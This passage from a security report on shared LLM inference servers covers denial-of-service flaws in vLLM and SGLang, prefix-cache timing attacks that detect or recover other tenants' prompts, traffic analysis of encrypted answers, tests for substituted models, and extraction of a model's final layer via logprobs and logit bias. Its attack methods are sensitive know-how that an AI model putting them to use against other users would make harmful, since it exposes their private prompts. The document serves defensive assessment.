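Zhao and colleagues tested two engines, vLLM (0.18.0 and 0.19.0) and SGLang (0.5.10.post1), in versions that are now old. vLLM's *Release v0.28.0* alone contains 584 code changes, so an operator can't assume that a particular fault remains or that no new ones have appeared.

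The small model ran fast on a powerful GPU, so an overloaded machine can't explain the slowdown or the crash. But a small model spends relatively little time on each step, so extra CPU work takes up a larger share of that time. The same interference might be less severe on the bank's larger model. The researchers tested only their own servers, and no public evidence shows that attackers have used these faults against real tenants. The attacker in their experiments couldn't choose a victim.

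An older, much larger sample supports the broader point that a tester can't rely on crashes. In *A First Look at Bugs in LLM Inference Engines*, Liu, Zhang and colleagues (2025) examined 929 bugs in llama.cpp, vLLM, DeepSpeed, MLC-LLM and TensorRT-LLM. They randomly sampled bug reports that were closed as of 1 December 2024, discarded those that didn't describe a real engine bug, and spent more than 500 hours classifying the rest by hand. Two people independently labelled half of the reports and agreed almost perfectly.

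The study identifies 28 root causes and six kinds of symptom: crashes, unexpected output, failed features, abnormal performance, hangs and silent errors. More than 35% of all the bugs showed symptoms other than a crash. The total includes 136 bugs that appeared when installing or starting the engine, 132 of which were crashes. Among the other 793 bugs, the share without a crash must be around 40% or more.

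These were ordinary bugs, and most probably gave an attacker nothing useful. The study doesn't count how many needed concurrent requests. It probably underestimates silent errors, because people report only what they notice. Symptoms and causes were similar across the five engines, so a flaw found in one is some reason to look for it in the others.

### Single requests that exhaust a server

Some denial-of-service attacks don't depend on timing. NVD's *CVE-2025-48956 Detail* records that, before version 0.10.1.1, a single web request with an enormous header could use up a vLLM server's memory without a login. Later flaws similarly involve a limit that is missing, applied too late, enforced on only one route or changed by another component.

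vLLM set no limit on the number of alternative answers a client could request, according to the tracker of NixOS, a Linux distribution. It copied the request once for each answer before scheduling any of the copies, so a huge number could freeze the server and exhaust its memory. INCIBE's *CVE-2026-73559* (2026) describes a list of prompts with no maximum length, where each prompt took up its own place in the engine.

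INCIBE's *CVE-2026-55646* (2026) reports that vLLM read an entire audio upload into memory before checking it against the 25 MB limit, so a 10 GB file would occupy 10 GB of memory before the server refused it. Lutra Security's *CVE-2026-71486* (2026) describes a similar flaw in routes that turn token numbers back into text, which did all that work before enforcing the configured limits.

Image libraries cap the number of pixels they will decode. In CVE-2026-116177, the code for one family of models, Nemotron-VL, changed that cap for the whole process when it started, according to *vLLM Patches Unauth Memory DoS in 0.25.0* (Ferris, 2026). An attacker without a login could then use a crafted image to exhaust the server's memory.

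| What went wrong with the limit | Input | Affected vLLM versions |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Missing | Number of alternative answers | 0.1.0 to before 0.19.0 |
| Missing | Number of prompts in one request | 0.19.0 to before 0.26.0 |
| Applied too late | Audio uploads | 0.22.0 to 0.23.0 |
| Applied too late | Token numbers to turn back into text | Before 0.26.0 |
| Applied on one route but not another | Number of video frames | 0.7.0 to before 0.19.0 |
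| Changed for the whole process | Image size | 0.10.2 to 0.24.x |

Upgrading to 0.19.0 to fix the first flaw in the table would have introduced the second. Testing needs to cover the limits themselves on every route after each upgrade.

Even a short text can consume excessive resources or crash a worker. Until vLLM 0.20.0, a prompt that spelled out the model's internal marker for an image, without supplying an image, could crash a worker, according to another NixOS entry. This flaw matters particularly for the bank's chatbot because customers control the wording of their messages, even if they control nothing else. Cybersecurity Help's *SB2026010936* (2026) lists crafted input that exhausts resources in the code that prepares prompts for models that accept images (CVE-2025-46560). Cybersecurity Help's *SB2025121147* describes resource exhaustion through a chat template that the caller supplies.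 A complicated output schema could plausibly have the same effect, since the server has to compile it into a grammar before generating anything.

Other engines have similar problems. OffSeq's *CVE-2026-112082* (2026) records a denial-of-service flaw in SGLang's scheduler in versions up to 0.5.19. According to a November listing from OffSeq, a route in the proxy of LMDeploy 0.9.0 to 0.18.0 lets an outsider exhaust memory without logging in. An operator who moved to 0.12.3 to stop the server from fetching internal links would still have this flaw.

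### Limits, quotas and separation, and what they cost

A limit has to apply before the server does resource-intensive work, so the bank should set limits on upload size, prompt length, number of prompts and number of answers at the gateway, and not depend only on the engine's own checks. The limits can differ by key. The chatbot needs one answer per request and no audio, so the gateway can refuse its requests for audio or multiple answers with almost no effect on the chatbot. The coding tool may need several answers per request.

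How many answers to allow per request depends on memory. On the bank's model, an answer of 1,000 tokens uses about 330 MB of KV cache. A request for 64 such answers needs about 21 GB, or 14% of the 150 GB on each server, and a request for 128 needs 28%. A request for 16,384, vLLM's default maximum, would need more than 5 TB, so the engine would have to work through the answers in turns while other tenants competed for the same memory.

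Quotas that count requests are a poor defence against the starvation attack, because that client never had more than one request running. The gateway should instead count tokens and processing time for each tenant, and cancel requests that run too long. This will sometimes cut off legitimate work, such as a summary of a very long contract. Quotas don't help when a single request can exhaust the server.

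Changes to the engine can reduce throughput. The contributor who proposed clearing reused cache blocks measured a loss of 2.2% with five requests at a time and 5.4% with twenty, so the loss may be higher on a busy server. The benchmark used only 30 requests at each level of load, on the same small model as most of GRIEF's tests. Accepting that loss would make little sense if rounding turns out to be the cause.

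Batch invariance could require even more computation if it means giving up prefix caching. Suppose 500 tokens of new text follow the chatbot's 1,500 tokens of standing instructions. The engine has to process 512 tokens with prefix caching and all 2,000 without it, nearly four times as many. The bank might accept the extra processing on a test server, or for a few tasks where a changed answer would be serious, but probably not for every customer.

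The vLLM project recommends giving each tenant a separate engine, which removes most of these interactions but is expensive for a large model. The bank's model fills all four GPUs in a server, so three tenants with separate engines would need three servers instead of two. Tenants could also no longer use each other's idle capacity.

A cheaper arrangement puts the chatbot on one server and the two internal tools on the other. The bank needs no new hardware, but the chatbot has no second server to fall back on if its server crashes, and it can't borrow capacity during busy hours. The chatbot's customers would also still share an engine. To check this arrangement, the bank should run traces that imitate many customers at once. It should run them on a copy of the system, because a successful test could cut off real customers.

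## What timing, caching and message sizes reveal about other users

One user of the bank's servers may learn something about another even when every request gets a correct answer on time. If users share a prefix cache, the server replies faster when someone has already sent the same opening text, so anyone with access to the endpoint can test a guess by sending it and timing the reply. Someone watching the network, even without an account, can try to infer the topic of encrypted answers from the size and timing of the messages.

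### How a shared cache gives away earlier prompts

*Governing the KV Cache* (2026) explains that, by default, cache lookups ignore who sent a request. A short time to first token can therefore indicate that another tenant has sent some of the same text. Some services also report the number of cached tokens with each answer, which makes it unnecessary to measure timing.

Suppose a developer at the bank has a copy of a confidential draft contract and wants to know whether the legal department is working on it. The developer sends the summariser's instructions followed by the contract, and the first token arrives much sooner than usual for a 10,000-token prompt. Someone has probably summarised that contract recently. The developer would need to know the summariser's instructions word for word, because a difference near the start prevents a match. The developer would also have to send the prompt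 before the engine evicts the contract from its cache.

*The Early Bird Catches the Leak* (2024) describes a similar leak in semantic caches, which store whole answers and return them for questions with a similar meaning. If a gateway keeps a semantic cache, separating tenants inside the engine doesn't fix this leak.

### An audit of 17 providers

Gu, Li and colleagues tested 17 commercial providers in September and October 2024 for *Auditing Prompt Caching in Language Model APIs* (2025). They sent a prompt of 5,000 random letters from a "victim" account they controlled, then sent a prompt with the same first 95% from their own "attacker" account. For comparison, they also timed fresh random prompts, which no cache could contain. They limited every answer to one token so the total response time equalled the time to first token.

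The tests began with a single account repeating its own prompt, then moved on to two users in one organisation and finally to users in different organisations. Each test compared 250 response times for repeated prompts with 250 for new ones. Some providers seemed to spread requests over several servers with separate caches, so the victim sometimes had to send a prompt 25 times before the attacker could detect it. A test of that size cost between $1.69 and $8.44 on the chat models.

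Gu and colleagues detected caching at eight providers. Seven of them shared a cache between unrelated customers: Azure, Deep Infra, Fireworks, Lepton, OpenAI, Perplexity and Replicate. At OpenAI and Azure, the shared cache was for an embedding model. OpenAI's chat model shared its cache only within an organisation, as its documentation said, and Anthropic's chat model did the same.

The researchers reported their findings to the providers in October 2024 and waited more than 60 days before publishing. At least five providers made changes, such as no longer sharing caches between organisations or correcting their documentation, and OpenAI fixed its embedding service. The list of seven therefore describes the services as they were in 2024.

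### The test on ten response times

Gu and colleagues used the two-sample Kolmogorov–Smirnov test, which compares two sets of measurements without assuming that they follow a particular distribution. For any time *t*, let F_hit(*t*) be the share of possible cache hits that took *t* or less, and F_miss(*t*) the same share for fresh prompts. The one-sided version of the test looks for the largest gap in the direction that caching would produce:

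D = the maximum over *t* of [F_hit(*t*) − F_miss(*t*)]

Here are ten invented response times, in milliseconds:

- possible hits: 180, 190, 200, 210, 260
- fresh prompts: 205, 240, 250, 270, 290

By 200 ms, three of the five possible hits and none of the fresh prompts have arrived, a gap of 0.6. No other time gives a larger gap, so D is 0.6.

If caching made no difference, every way of dividing the ten times into two groups of five would be equally likely. Of the 252 ways, 45 give a gap of 0.6 or more, so the chance of a false alarm is about 18%, which is far too high to accuse a provider. Even if all five possible hits had been faster than every fresh prompt, the chance would still be 1 in 252.

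With *n* samples in each group, the chance of a false alarm is roughly e^(−*n*D²). Gu and colleagues required this chance to be below 1 in 100 million, and lower still when they ran several tests on one service. With 250 samples in each group, the gap D must be at least about 0.27 to meet the basic threshold. An assessor who tested 100 routes at the usual 5% level would expect five false alarms even if none of the routes leaked.

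Network noise makes the gap smaller. Suppose a cache hit saves 50 ms and response times follow a bell curve with a standard deviation of 50 ms. The expected gap is then about 0.38, and about 130 samples in each group give a roughly even chance of passing the strict threshold. If the standard deviation is 100 ms, that number rises to about 470, and at 200 ms it rises to about 1,900. Measuring from a machine close to the server can therefore save a lot of requests.

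A negative result doesn't rule out a cache. DeepSeek's service reported cached tokens, but Gu and colleagues found no difference in its response times. A change in server load can also cause a false positive if the assessor sends all requests of one kind first. Sending the two kinds in random order avoids this.

### Gateways that put separate customers in one cache

A provider that separates its customers correctly can still leak information between them if a gateway presents them as a single customer. *CacheProbe* (Fahey, 2026) repeated the audit on OpenAI, Groq and Fireworks in late 2025. Fahey found no cache sharing between accounts that connected directly, including at Fireworks, where Gu and colleagues had found it a year earlier. He then sent requests through OpenRouter, a commercial gateway that uses its own credentials with each provider by default.

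Through OpenRouter, separate accounts clearly shared caches at Groq and Fireworks. At OpenAI, only 4.8% of the test requests were reported as cache hits, well below Fahey's threshold of 50%, although two accounts are very unlikely to have sent the same thousands of random letters by chance. The sharing disappeared when each user supplied their own provider key.

*KeyPooling* (Sun, Cai et al., 2026) traced the cause in five open-source gateways, including LiteLLM, none of which gave each customer a separate provider credential by default. When two customers shared a credential, all five gateways let one customer detect the other's prompts at both OpenAI and Anthropic. Of 28 popular model listings on OpenRouter, 12 had at least one leaking route, one showed no leak, 11 had inconclusive tests, and four were not tested.

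The bank would have the same problem if its gateway sent overflow traffic to an outside provider under a single key. Its three applications would then share a cache there, even if the bank had separated them on its own servers.

### From recognising a prompt to recovering one

An attacker who already has a text needs only one good measurement to learn whether someone else sent it. Recovering an unknown text is much harder because the attacker has to guess it piece by piece, and any mistake ruins the guesses that follow. The chance of recovering 100 tokens without an error is about 37% with 99% accuracy on each token, and about 0.003% with 90% accuracy. Repeating a measurement doesn't help much, since the first attempt puts the attacker's own guess in the cache. Gu and colleagues tried to extract prompts from commercial services and could not do it reliably.

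Wu, Zhang and colleagues (2025), in *I Know What You Asked*, a paper presented at the NDSS security conference, had more success on a server of their own. They used SGLang with a scheduler that moves waiting requests forward if more of their text is already in the cache. The order of the replies therefore revealed whether a guess was right, and the attacker didn't need precise timing. The attack assumes that:

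- the attacker's requests reach the same GPU as the victim's
- the attacker knows the tokenizer and how the scheduler works
- nothing stops the attacker from sending a large number of short requests
- the victim's text stays in the cache throughout

Wu and colleagues report average success rates of 95% when the attacker had no prior knowledge of the prompt, 98% when the attacker knew the user's input and was trying to recover the template, and 99% when the attacker knew the template and was trying to recover the input. These figures count partial recoveries as successes. Of the 180 prompts in the hardest set, the attack with no prior knowledge recovered 56 completely and 102 partly, and failed on 22.

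Prior knowledge greatly reduced the number of guesses an attacker needed. One fragment of an unusual name took 4,093 guesses without background knowledge and 24 with it. In another case, an attacker who knew a health template needed 60 guesses to recover a user's gender, age, weight and height. These counts exclude the extra requests the attacker sent to make the order of replies visible. The attack recovered less text once the simulated load passed 200 users, who together sent less than one request per second, so a busy server would be harder to attack.

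The bank's vLLM servers are less exposed to this attack because they serve requests in order of arrival by default. They also reuse the cache in blocks of 16 tokens, so a correct guess usually makes no difference until it completes a block. Sun and colleagues found that less precise cache reports made words much harder to identify. They identified all 192 words in a test set when the reports were accurate to one token, but only 16 or 17 when the reports were in steps of eight tokens.

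The same researchers recovered a secret through a commercial gateway, under very favourable conditions. The secret was eight words, each chosen from four that the attacker knew, giving 65,536 possibilities. The experiment took 258 requests, half of them a control run without the victim. With 2,048 possible words in each position, the same method would need 98,370 requests. Sun and colleagues found no production service from which they could reliably extract arbitrary text.

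Caches that reuse text from the middle of a prompt may widen the problem. *Agent-Assisted Side-Channel Attacks on Non-Prefix KV Cache in RAG* (2026) tests attacks on such caches in systems that insert retrieved documents into prompts. It simulates a multi-tenant service and varies how much the attackers know beforehand.

### What encrypted answers reveal

The encryption that protects web traffic keeps the length of a message almost unchanged:

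encrypted size = original size + a constant

If a service sends each token separately, an observer can work out each token's length from the size of the message. The pauses between messages add more information.

*Whisper Leak* (McDonald and Bar Or, 2025) tested whether these patterns reveal the topic of a question. The two Microsoft researchers used a language model to help write 100 versions of a question on one topic, the legality of money laundering. They sent each version 100 times to each of 28 models and mixed in about 11,700 unrelated questions from Quora. They trained classifiers on the sizes and timing of the encrypted messages and tested them on 20 versions held out of training.

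Each classifier's score is its average precision, which combines precision and recall over all possible settings of the classifier. Precision is the share of flagged conversations that are about the topic, and recall is the share of conversations about the topic that the classifier flags. A perfect score is 100%, and the best classifier for each model scored between 71.2% and 100%. The paper's text says that 17 models exceeded 98%, but its table shows 13 at 98.0% or above and 17 above 97%.

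These scores come from data in which nearly half of the conversations were about money laundering. McDonald and Bar Or also made a more realistic projection, with one such conversation for every 10,000 others. They estimate that, for 17 of the models, an observer could find 20% of the money-laundering conversations with no false alarms.

The data support that estimate only weakly. Even if all 11,716 unrelated questions had been in the test set and none had caused a false alarm, the true false-alarm rate could still be as high as about 1 in 3,900, at 95% confidence. At that rate, an observer monitoring 10,000 conversations would expect 2.6 false alarms and 0.2 correct detections, so only about 7% of the flagged conversations would be about the topic. *Whisper Leak* (2025), Microsoft's own account of the work, also warns that its estimates are projections from limited data.

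An attacker needs to see the user's traffic, as an internet provider or someone on the same Wi-Fi network can, and to train on traffic from the same model. The experiment covered single questions about one topic. Longer conversations might reveal more, but ordinary network traffic is messier than the recordings.

OpenAI and xAI deployed protections in August 2025, Mistral in September and Microsoft in October. OpenAI and Microsoft add a field of random text of varying length to each message, and Mistral does something similar. Other providers declined to act or never replied. Auditors of WhatsApp's confidential AI processing found that it did not mask the size of its outputs.

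Padding lowered the attack's average precision against one Microsoft-hosted model from 97.5% to 92.9%. Microsoft says the remaining risk is no longer practical. That is plausible for this attack despite the high score, because a small drop can matter a great deal when the topic is rare. In the main experiment, an observer targeting a model with a score of 93.4% achieved only 2.3% precision at 10% recall. A better classifier could change Microsoft's conclusion.

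### What each defence stops and what it costs

Researchers disagree about how much separate caches for each user slow responses. Gu and colleagues expected them to keep most of the benefit of caching, because different users rarely send long prompts with the same opening. *Mirage* (Yan and Zhang, 2026) reports that separation raised the median time to first token by about 45% on a model with 14 billion parameters, and several-fold on smaller models under heavier load. The slowdown depends on how much text an application puts in front of every user's message.

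If each of the bank's customers had a separate cache salt, a typical first message to the chatbot would take as much computation as it would with prefix caching switched off. Later messages would take less, because customers could still reuse their own cached conversations. The cache would also need a separate copy of the chatbot's standing instructions for each active customer. Each copy takes about 0.49 GB, so a hundred would fill about a third of the cache on one server.

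| Defence | What it stops | What remains | Cost |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| A cache or salt for each customer | One customer detecting another's prompts | Leaks from caches outside the engine | Repeated work on shared instructions |
| A salt for each application | Users of one application probing another | Customers of the same application can still probe each other | Little, if the applications' prompts begin differently |
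| Sharing only the public opening text | Detection of the private text after it | Mistakes about which text is public | 1.7–2.5% in Sun and colleagues' model |
| Delaying suspicious replies | Repeated guessing by timing | The first few guesses, and any reported token counts | Slower replies for some users |
| Random padding | Reading exact token lengths | Timing and overall length | Bandwidth, but almost no delay |
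| Grouping tokens | Detailed sizes and timing | A coarser pattern | Text arrives later and in bursts |
| Dummy messages | Some of the size and timing pattern | A weaker version of the pattern | Two to three times the traffic |

Sun and colleagues estimate that full separation would multiply input costs by 2.29 to 3.14 for applications with long public instructions. Sharing only those instructions avoids most of this increase. The bank can't share them selectively with vLLM's salt alone, because requests with different salts share no blocks. *Selective KV-Cache Sharing to Mitigate Timing Side-Channels in LLM Inference* (2025) proposes detecting sensitive text automatically and separating only that text. Compared with full separation, this cut the added delay by up to about 41%, but any secret the detector misses stays exposed.

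Yan and Zhang propose keeping the shared cache and watching for many different guesses after the same opening. The service then delays its replies to look like cache misses, while the GPU does other work. This can't help if the service reports cached tokens to the caller.

A salt protects the bank only if the gateway derives it from the caller's verified identity and overwrites any value the caller supplies. When Sun and colleagues let customers set a similar field themselves, a customer could restore cache sharing with another customer by copying that customer's value. One of LiteLLM's routes dropped the field.

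McDonald and Bar Or simulated sending tokens in groups of five, which removed most of the risk from traffic analysis for most of the models they tried. However, the attack's score against one OpenAI model fell only from 98.2% to 94.8%, and it still scored about 99% against Alibaba's models, which already sent about four tokens at a time. At 50 tokens per second, grouping five tokens delays the first text by 80 ms, which few readers would notice. Padding adds no such delay, but the researchers don't report how much extra bandwidth it uses. If a message already takes up 250 bytes, an average of 16 bytes of padding would add about 6%.

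*A Large-Scale Benchmark and Risk Assessment of Traffic Analysis Attacks* (2026) argues that a defence has to change the whole traffic pattern, because message sizes, pauses and bursts each leak some information. Padding also has to stay on the messages as they cross the exposed part of the network. If the bank's engine pads its messages but the chatbot strips the extra field before streaming the text to a customer's phone, an observer on the customer's Wi-Fi sees the original lengths.

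### Testing with accounts and traffic the assessor owns

If the service reports cached tokens, an assessor can test for a shared cache with two accounts and the four-request sequence that Sun and colleagues used:

1. Account A sends a long, newly generated random text. The count should be zero.
2. Account B sends the same text. A count above zero means that the accounts share a cache.
3. Account A repeats the text. A count above zero confirms that caching works.
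4. Account B sends a different random text. The count should be zero again.

If the third count is zero, the test is inconclusive. Because the text is random, any match comes from the assessor's own accounts, so the test reveals nothing about real customers. At the bank, each server keeps its own cache, and the second request may reach a different server from the first, so the assessor should repeat the sequence many times. The assessor should also test each pair of application keys and any fallback route. If the endpoint doesn't report counts, the assessor can use the same two accounts to collect response times for the two-sample test.

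The assessor needs a separate check for two test customers of the chatbot, because both use the same gateway key. If the assessor has access to the engine's incoming requests, they can see whether the two customers' requests carry different salts.

To check whether message sizes reveal text, the assessor records encrypted traffic on their own device while asking the service to repeat a fixed text. If pieces of three, eight and five letters arrive as messages of 203, 208 and 205 bytes every time, the service isn't padding them. If the topics are sensitive enough to justify more work, the assessor can train a classifier to recognise a topic from the traffic their own questions produce, test it on wordings left out of the training, and report how many false alarms to expect when the topic is rare.

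A low false-alarm probability in the two-sample test shows that a difference exists, but not that an attacker can use it. With enough samples, an assessor could detect that cache hits are 2 ms faster on a network where response times vary by 100 ms. But an attacker gets only one clean measurement of each guess and would do little better than chance. The assessor should also report how often a single measurement correctly distinguishes a hit from a miss.

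The risk also depends on how useful the information is to an attacker. Learning that someone uses a public prompt template is almost useless, and with thousands of tenants the attacker can't tell who it was. At the bank, an attacker could benefit greatly from learning that someone has summarised a particular draft contract, and only one department is likely to have sent it.

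## Checking which model is served and what its outputs reveal about its weights

Someone who rents a model sees only its answers and whatever details the provider sends with them. One of those details is the model's name, which *Ventor-QTest* (2026) describes as a claim rather than cryptographic proof. An assessor can check the claim by measuring which answers the endpoint gives and how often. An outsider can also use these measurements, especially any probabilities returned with the answers, to learn something about the model's weights.

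Suppose the bank's gateway sends overflow traffic to an outside provider, which says it serves the same open-weight model as the bank. The bank can compare the provider's answers with those from its own copy, which customers of a closed model can't do.

### How a changed service changes the answers

A provider can save a lot of money through quantization, which compresses a model by rounding its weights. Storing each weight in 4 bits instead of 16 cuts a 140 GB model to 35 GB, so it needs fewer GPUs. The rounding shifts the model's scores slightly, which changes the chosen token only where two candidates had close scores. In *DiFR*, Karvonen, Reuter and colleagues (2025) found that after minor changes of this kind, more than 95% of tokens often still matched those of the trusted version.

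The answers of a smaller or unrelated model usually differ much more. Changing the chat template or adding a hidden prompt changes the text the model receives but not its weights. Answers also depend on settings such as the temperature, which controls how random the sampling is, and whether the model reasons before it answers.

Some sellers seem to serve a different model from the one they advertise. *Real Money, Fake Models* (2026) examines "shadow APIs", unofficial services that sell access under the names of well-known models. One service advertised GPT-5 at the official price, but its answers matched the profile of GLM-4-9B, a small open model.

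### Testing for a difference

Gao, Liang and Guestrin (2024), in *Model Equality Testing*, compared a sample of answers from a trusted copy with a sample from the endpoint. Their test counts the positions at which two answers to the same prompt agree, then calculates a distance called the maximum mean discrepancy (MMD):

MMD = (average agreement within the trusted sample) + (average agreement within the endpoint's sample) − 2 × (average agreement between the two samples)

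For a small invented example, the bank asks each service 100 times to name a fruit in one word.

| | Apple | Mango | Pear |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Bank's own copy | 70 | 20 | 10 |
| Outside provider | 40 | 50 | 10 |

Two answers from the bank's copy agree with probability 0.7² + 0.2² + 0.1² = 0.54, two from the provider with probability 0.42, and one from each with probability 0.39. The MMD is therefore 0.54 + 0.42 − 2 × 0.39 = 0.18. It would be close to zero if both services gave the same answers equally often. To check whether chance could explain the difference, the bank can repeatedly split the 200 answers into two random groups and recalculate the MMD. Fewer than one split in 10,000 would produce an MMD this large.

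The bank now knows that the services differ, but not why. The 50 mangoes could have come from a cheaper model, or from the right model with a hidden prompt about tropical holidays, an outdated template or its reasoning switched off. The table would look the same in each case, and asking another thousand times would only make the bank more certain of the difference. The test also can't show whether the provider meant to deceive anyone or made a configuration mistake.

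In simulations with about ten answers to each of 25 prompts, Gao and colleagues' test had a median detection rate of 77.4% for compressed or watermarked models. In the summer of 2024, they tested 31 commercial endpoints for four of Meta's Llama models, at less than $1 per audit. Eleven endpoints gave outputs that differed from those of Meta's published weights. Perplexity's endpoints failed every test, and their answers for Llama 3 8B differed from the original's about as much as GPT-3.5 Turbo's did. But those answers were also less varied than the original's, which a sampling setting could explain as well as a different model could. Together AI's endpoints passed every test. The paper states that Liang, a co-author, co-founded Together AI and that no provider saw the results before publication.

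### When these tests fail

Cai, Shi and colleagues (2025), in *Are You Getting What You Pay For?*, examined how a dishonest provider could pass such tests. Programs trained to recognise a model's writing style were right only about half the time when telling compressed models from the originals, no better than guessing. The MMD test also rarely detected compression in the smaller models tested. With a larger model, it did no better than chance when the provider sent only 20% of requests to the compressed version.

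Asking a model for its name doesn't help much, because a hidden prompt can tell it to give a different one. Benchmarks are a poor test for compression because compression barely changes the scores, and a provider that doesn't disclose its temperature setting can blame a low score on it. Providers can also recognise well-known test questions and send only those to the genuine model.

Comparing answers word for word rejects honest providers. Cai and colleagues sent 100 prompts to several services with random sampling switched off, and none of the services matched the researchers' own copies of the models on every prompt. Rounding differences between GPUs and batches are enough to cause such mismatches. *Verifying LLM Inference to Detect Model Weight Exfiltration* (2025) reports the same effect on OpenAI's service, where repeated requests with a fixed random seed occasionally produced answers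 that differed at a few tokens.

A detected difference may not matter to the customer either. *Ventor-QTest* measured how far several hosted versions of DeepSeek's models deviated from a reference, and found little connection between the size of the deviation and accuracy on GPQA-Diamond, a set of hard science questions.

### Identifying the model instead

Parikh (2026), in *Forty Questions*, asked which known model an endpoint most resembles. He put 96 one-word questions, such as "Name a smell", to 94 models eight times each. An endpoint's answers then give each candidate model a score:

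sum over the answers of log [(*n* + 0.1) / (*N* + 0.1*V*)]

Here *n* is how many times the candidate model gave that answer before, *N* is how many times he asked it the question, and *V* is the number of different answers across all the models, plus one. If one model said "petrichor" in six of its eight answers, another said it in none of its eight, and *V* is 20, the fractions are 0.61 and 0.01. A single "petrichor" therefore favours the first model by 61 to 1. With forty answers, the method identified the right model 92.5% of the time.

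In October 2026, Parikh tested 96 endpoints of 13 open models on OpenRouter for $7.20. A separate equality test flagged 22 of the endpoints as different from other providers of the same model, but 18 of those 22 were still recognisably serving the advertised model. A difference between providers is therefore not enough to show that a model has been substituted. Parikh investigated the other four endpoints further.

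| Claimed model | Closest match | What the follow-up showed |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Llama 4 Maverick | Gemma 4 31B | It usually called itself Gemma, and its bills matched Gemma's token counts exactly |
| Kimi K2.5 | Kimi K2 | Other providers' K2.5 gave the same match with reasoning off, but an older model would too |
| Mistral Small 3.2 | Mistral Small 2603 | This was the developer's own service; it may serve a newer release or add a short hidden prompt |
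| DeepSeek V4 Flash | Qwen 3.8 27B, later Grok 4.5 | Unresolved |

The case against the first endpoint is strong because the three kinds of evidence are largely independent. The provider replied that it served Meta's official compressed release of Maverick, but didn't address the token counts. OpenRouter reproduced those counts on 15 October and no longer listed the endpoint by 20 October. Even this evidence doesn't show whether someone swapped the model deliberately or misconfigured a route.

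The method can only identify models it already has profiles for, so it would match an unknown model to the closest profile. A provider could also prepare for the questions, because they are published.

### Finding hidden prompts through the bill

A provider processes any hidden text with every request and usually charges for it. *AgentProv* (2026) compares the number of input tokens a provider reports with the number that the model's official template should produce. According to Parikh, the study found that 44% of 75 open-weight endpoints on OpenRouter departed from the official template. It also found that a hidden prompt made the MMD test reject genuine models 67% of the time.

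Parikh found that large amounts of text were added to prompts sent to some closed models. A one-line question billed as 12 input tokens on GPT-4o was billed as 1,247 on Grok 4.7. He sent the requests through OpenRouter, so either OpenRouter or the model's provider could have added the text. Billed token counts can also miss some additions. Five models gave the current date even though his prompts didn't include it and he wasn't billed for any extra text.

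### Verifying answers despite numerical noise

Karvonen and colleagues found a way to check sampled answers much more precisely. Many engines choose a token by adding a random number to every candidate's score and taking the highest total. The random numbers depend on a seed, so if the provider and the verifier use the same seed, they add the same numbers and should nearly always choose the same token.

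The verifier feeds the provider's finished answer through a trusted copy in one pass, which is cheaper than writing a new answer. For each token it calculates

δ = (highest total in the trusted copy) − (total for the token the provider chose)

Rounding is a likely explanation for a small gap but not for a large one, as in GRIEF's rule for corrupted answers. The verifier caps extreme values of δ so that a few outliers don't dominate, then averages over many tokens.

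In the experiments, more than 98% of tokens from honest setups matched exactly. Samples of 300 tokens were enough to distinguish almost perfectly between a model compressed to four bits and an honest one. Detecting compression of the KV cache alone was harder and typically took 1,000 to 5,000 tokens.

However, what counts as honest is partly the assessor's choice. For one model, a different but legitimate inference program deviated about as much as a compressed KV cache did. Before looking at the provider's results, the assessor needs to decide how much deviation to accept.

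Customers can already use the method without a shared seed by setting the temperature to zero, which removes the randomness from sampling. Karvonen and colleagues tested five providers of Llama 3.1 8B this way in November 2025. Groq's answers were close to the uncompressed model's, and SiliconFlow's were consistent with the 8-bit compression it advertised. Answers from Hyperbolic, Cerebras and DeepInfra deviated more. Cerebras and DeepInfra used an older chat template, which probably explains much of their difference. A dishonest provider could serve the right model at temperature zero and a different one at other temperatures, so checking ordinary traffic still requires the seed. The method also requires the weights, and the researchers hadn't tested it with speculative decoding.

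The bank can run a stricter test on its own two servers. If vLLM's batch invariance setting is on and the model, software and type of GPU are the same, repeated answers should be identical, so any difference would need an explanation. *LLM-42* (2026) reports that SGLang has adopted the same approach.

Model developers also test the companies that serve their models. Moonshot AI, which develops Kimi K2, compared how vendors' versions of the model handled tool calls. Karvonen and colleagues report that some versions were only 61–72% similar to the reference. They also describe a bug at Anthropic that stopped its service from choosing the most likely tokens and put Thai or Chinese characters into some English answers. The bug went unnoticed for weeks, although Anthropic was serving its own model and had no reason to deceive anyone. Providers should therefore run these tests on their own services.

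### How output scores can reveal part of a model

In the last step of a language model, a fixed matrix *W* turns a list of internal numbers, the hidden vector *h*, into one score for each token in the vocabulary:

*z* = *W* *h*

The hidden vector is much shorter than the vocabulary. *Stealing Part of a Production Language Model* (Carlini, Paleka and colleagues, 2024) describes an attack that used this fact to recover the whole output projection matrix, in an equivalent form, from two OpenAI models.

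A toy model with a six-word vocabulary and a hidden size of two shows how it works. The second column gives each word's row of *W*, which the outsider can't see. The remaining columns give each word's scores for three prompts, whose hidden vectors are (1, 2), (3, 1) and (5, 0).

| Word | Row of *W* | Prompt 1 | Prompt 2 | Prompt 3 |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| yes | (1, 0) | 1 | 3 | 5 |
| no | (0, 1) | 2 | 1 | 0 |
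| maybe | (1, 1) | 3 | 4 | 5 |
| card | (2, 1) | 4 | 7 | 10 |
| fee | (1, −1) | −1 | 2 | 5 |
| loan | (0, 2) | 4 | 2 | 0 |

For every word, the third score is twice the second minus the first. For "card", 2 × 7 − 4 = 10. The scores for any fourth prompt would also be a combination of the first two columns. The six scores therefore vary in only two independent ways instead of six, so the model's hidden size is two. In a real model, rounding makes the pattern inexact, so the researchers looked for the point at which further prompts added almost nothing but noise.

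The scores also reveal *W* itself, but only up to a change of coordinates. For example, doubling every number in *W* and halving the length of every hidden vector would leave the scores unchanged. The attack stops at this layer because the earlier ones aren't simple matrix multiplications. In Llama 65B, which has a vocabulary of 32,000 and a hidden size of 8,192, the layer holds about 262 million weights, or 0.4% of the total.

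No commercial service returned complete score lists, but some returned log-probabilities for the top few tokens and let callers raise or lower chosen tokens' scores through a "logit bias" field. A caller could use the two features together to work out the missing scores. With OpenAI's permission, Carlini and colleagues recovered the hidden size of its ada model (1,024) for about $1 and the final layer for about $4. They also found the hidden size of a GPT-3.5 Turbo model for about $200 and estimated that recovering its final layer would cost about $2,000.

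### What providers changed and what still leaks

The companion web page for *Stealing Part of a Production Language Model* (2024) says Google and OpenAI responded by limiting requests that use both log-probabilities and logit bias. The limits made the attack considerably more expensive but not impossible. Anthropic had never offered logit bias and wasn't vulnerable.

Later researchers found ways to learn something from less information:

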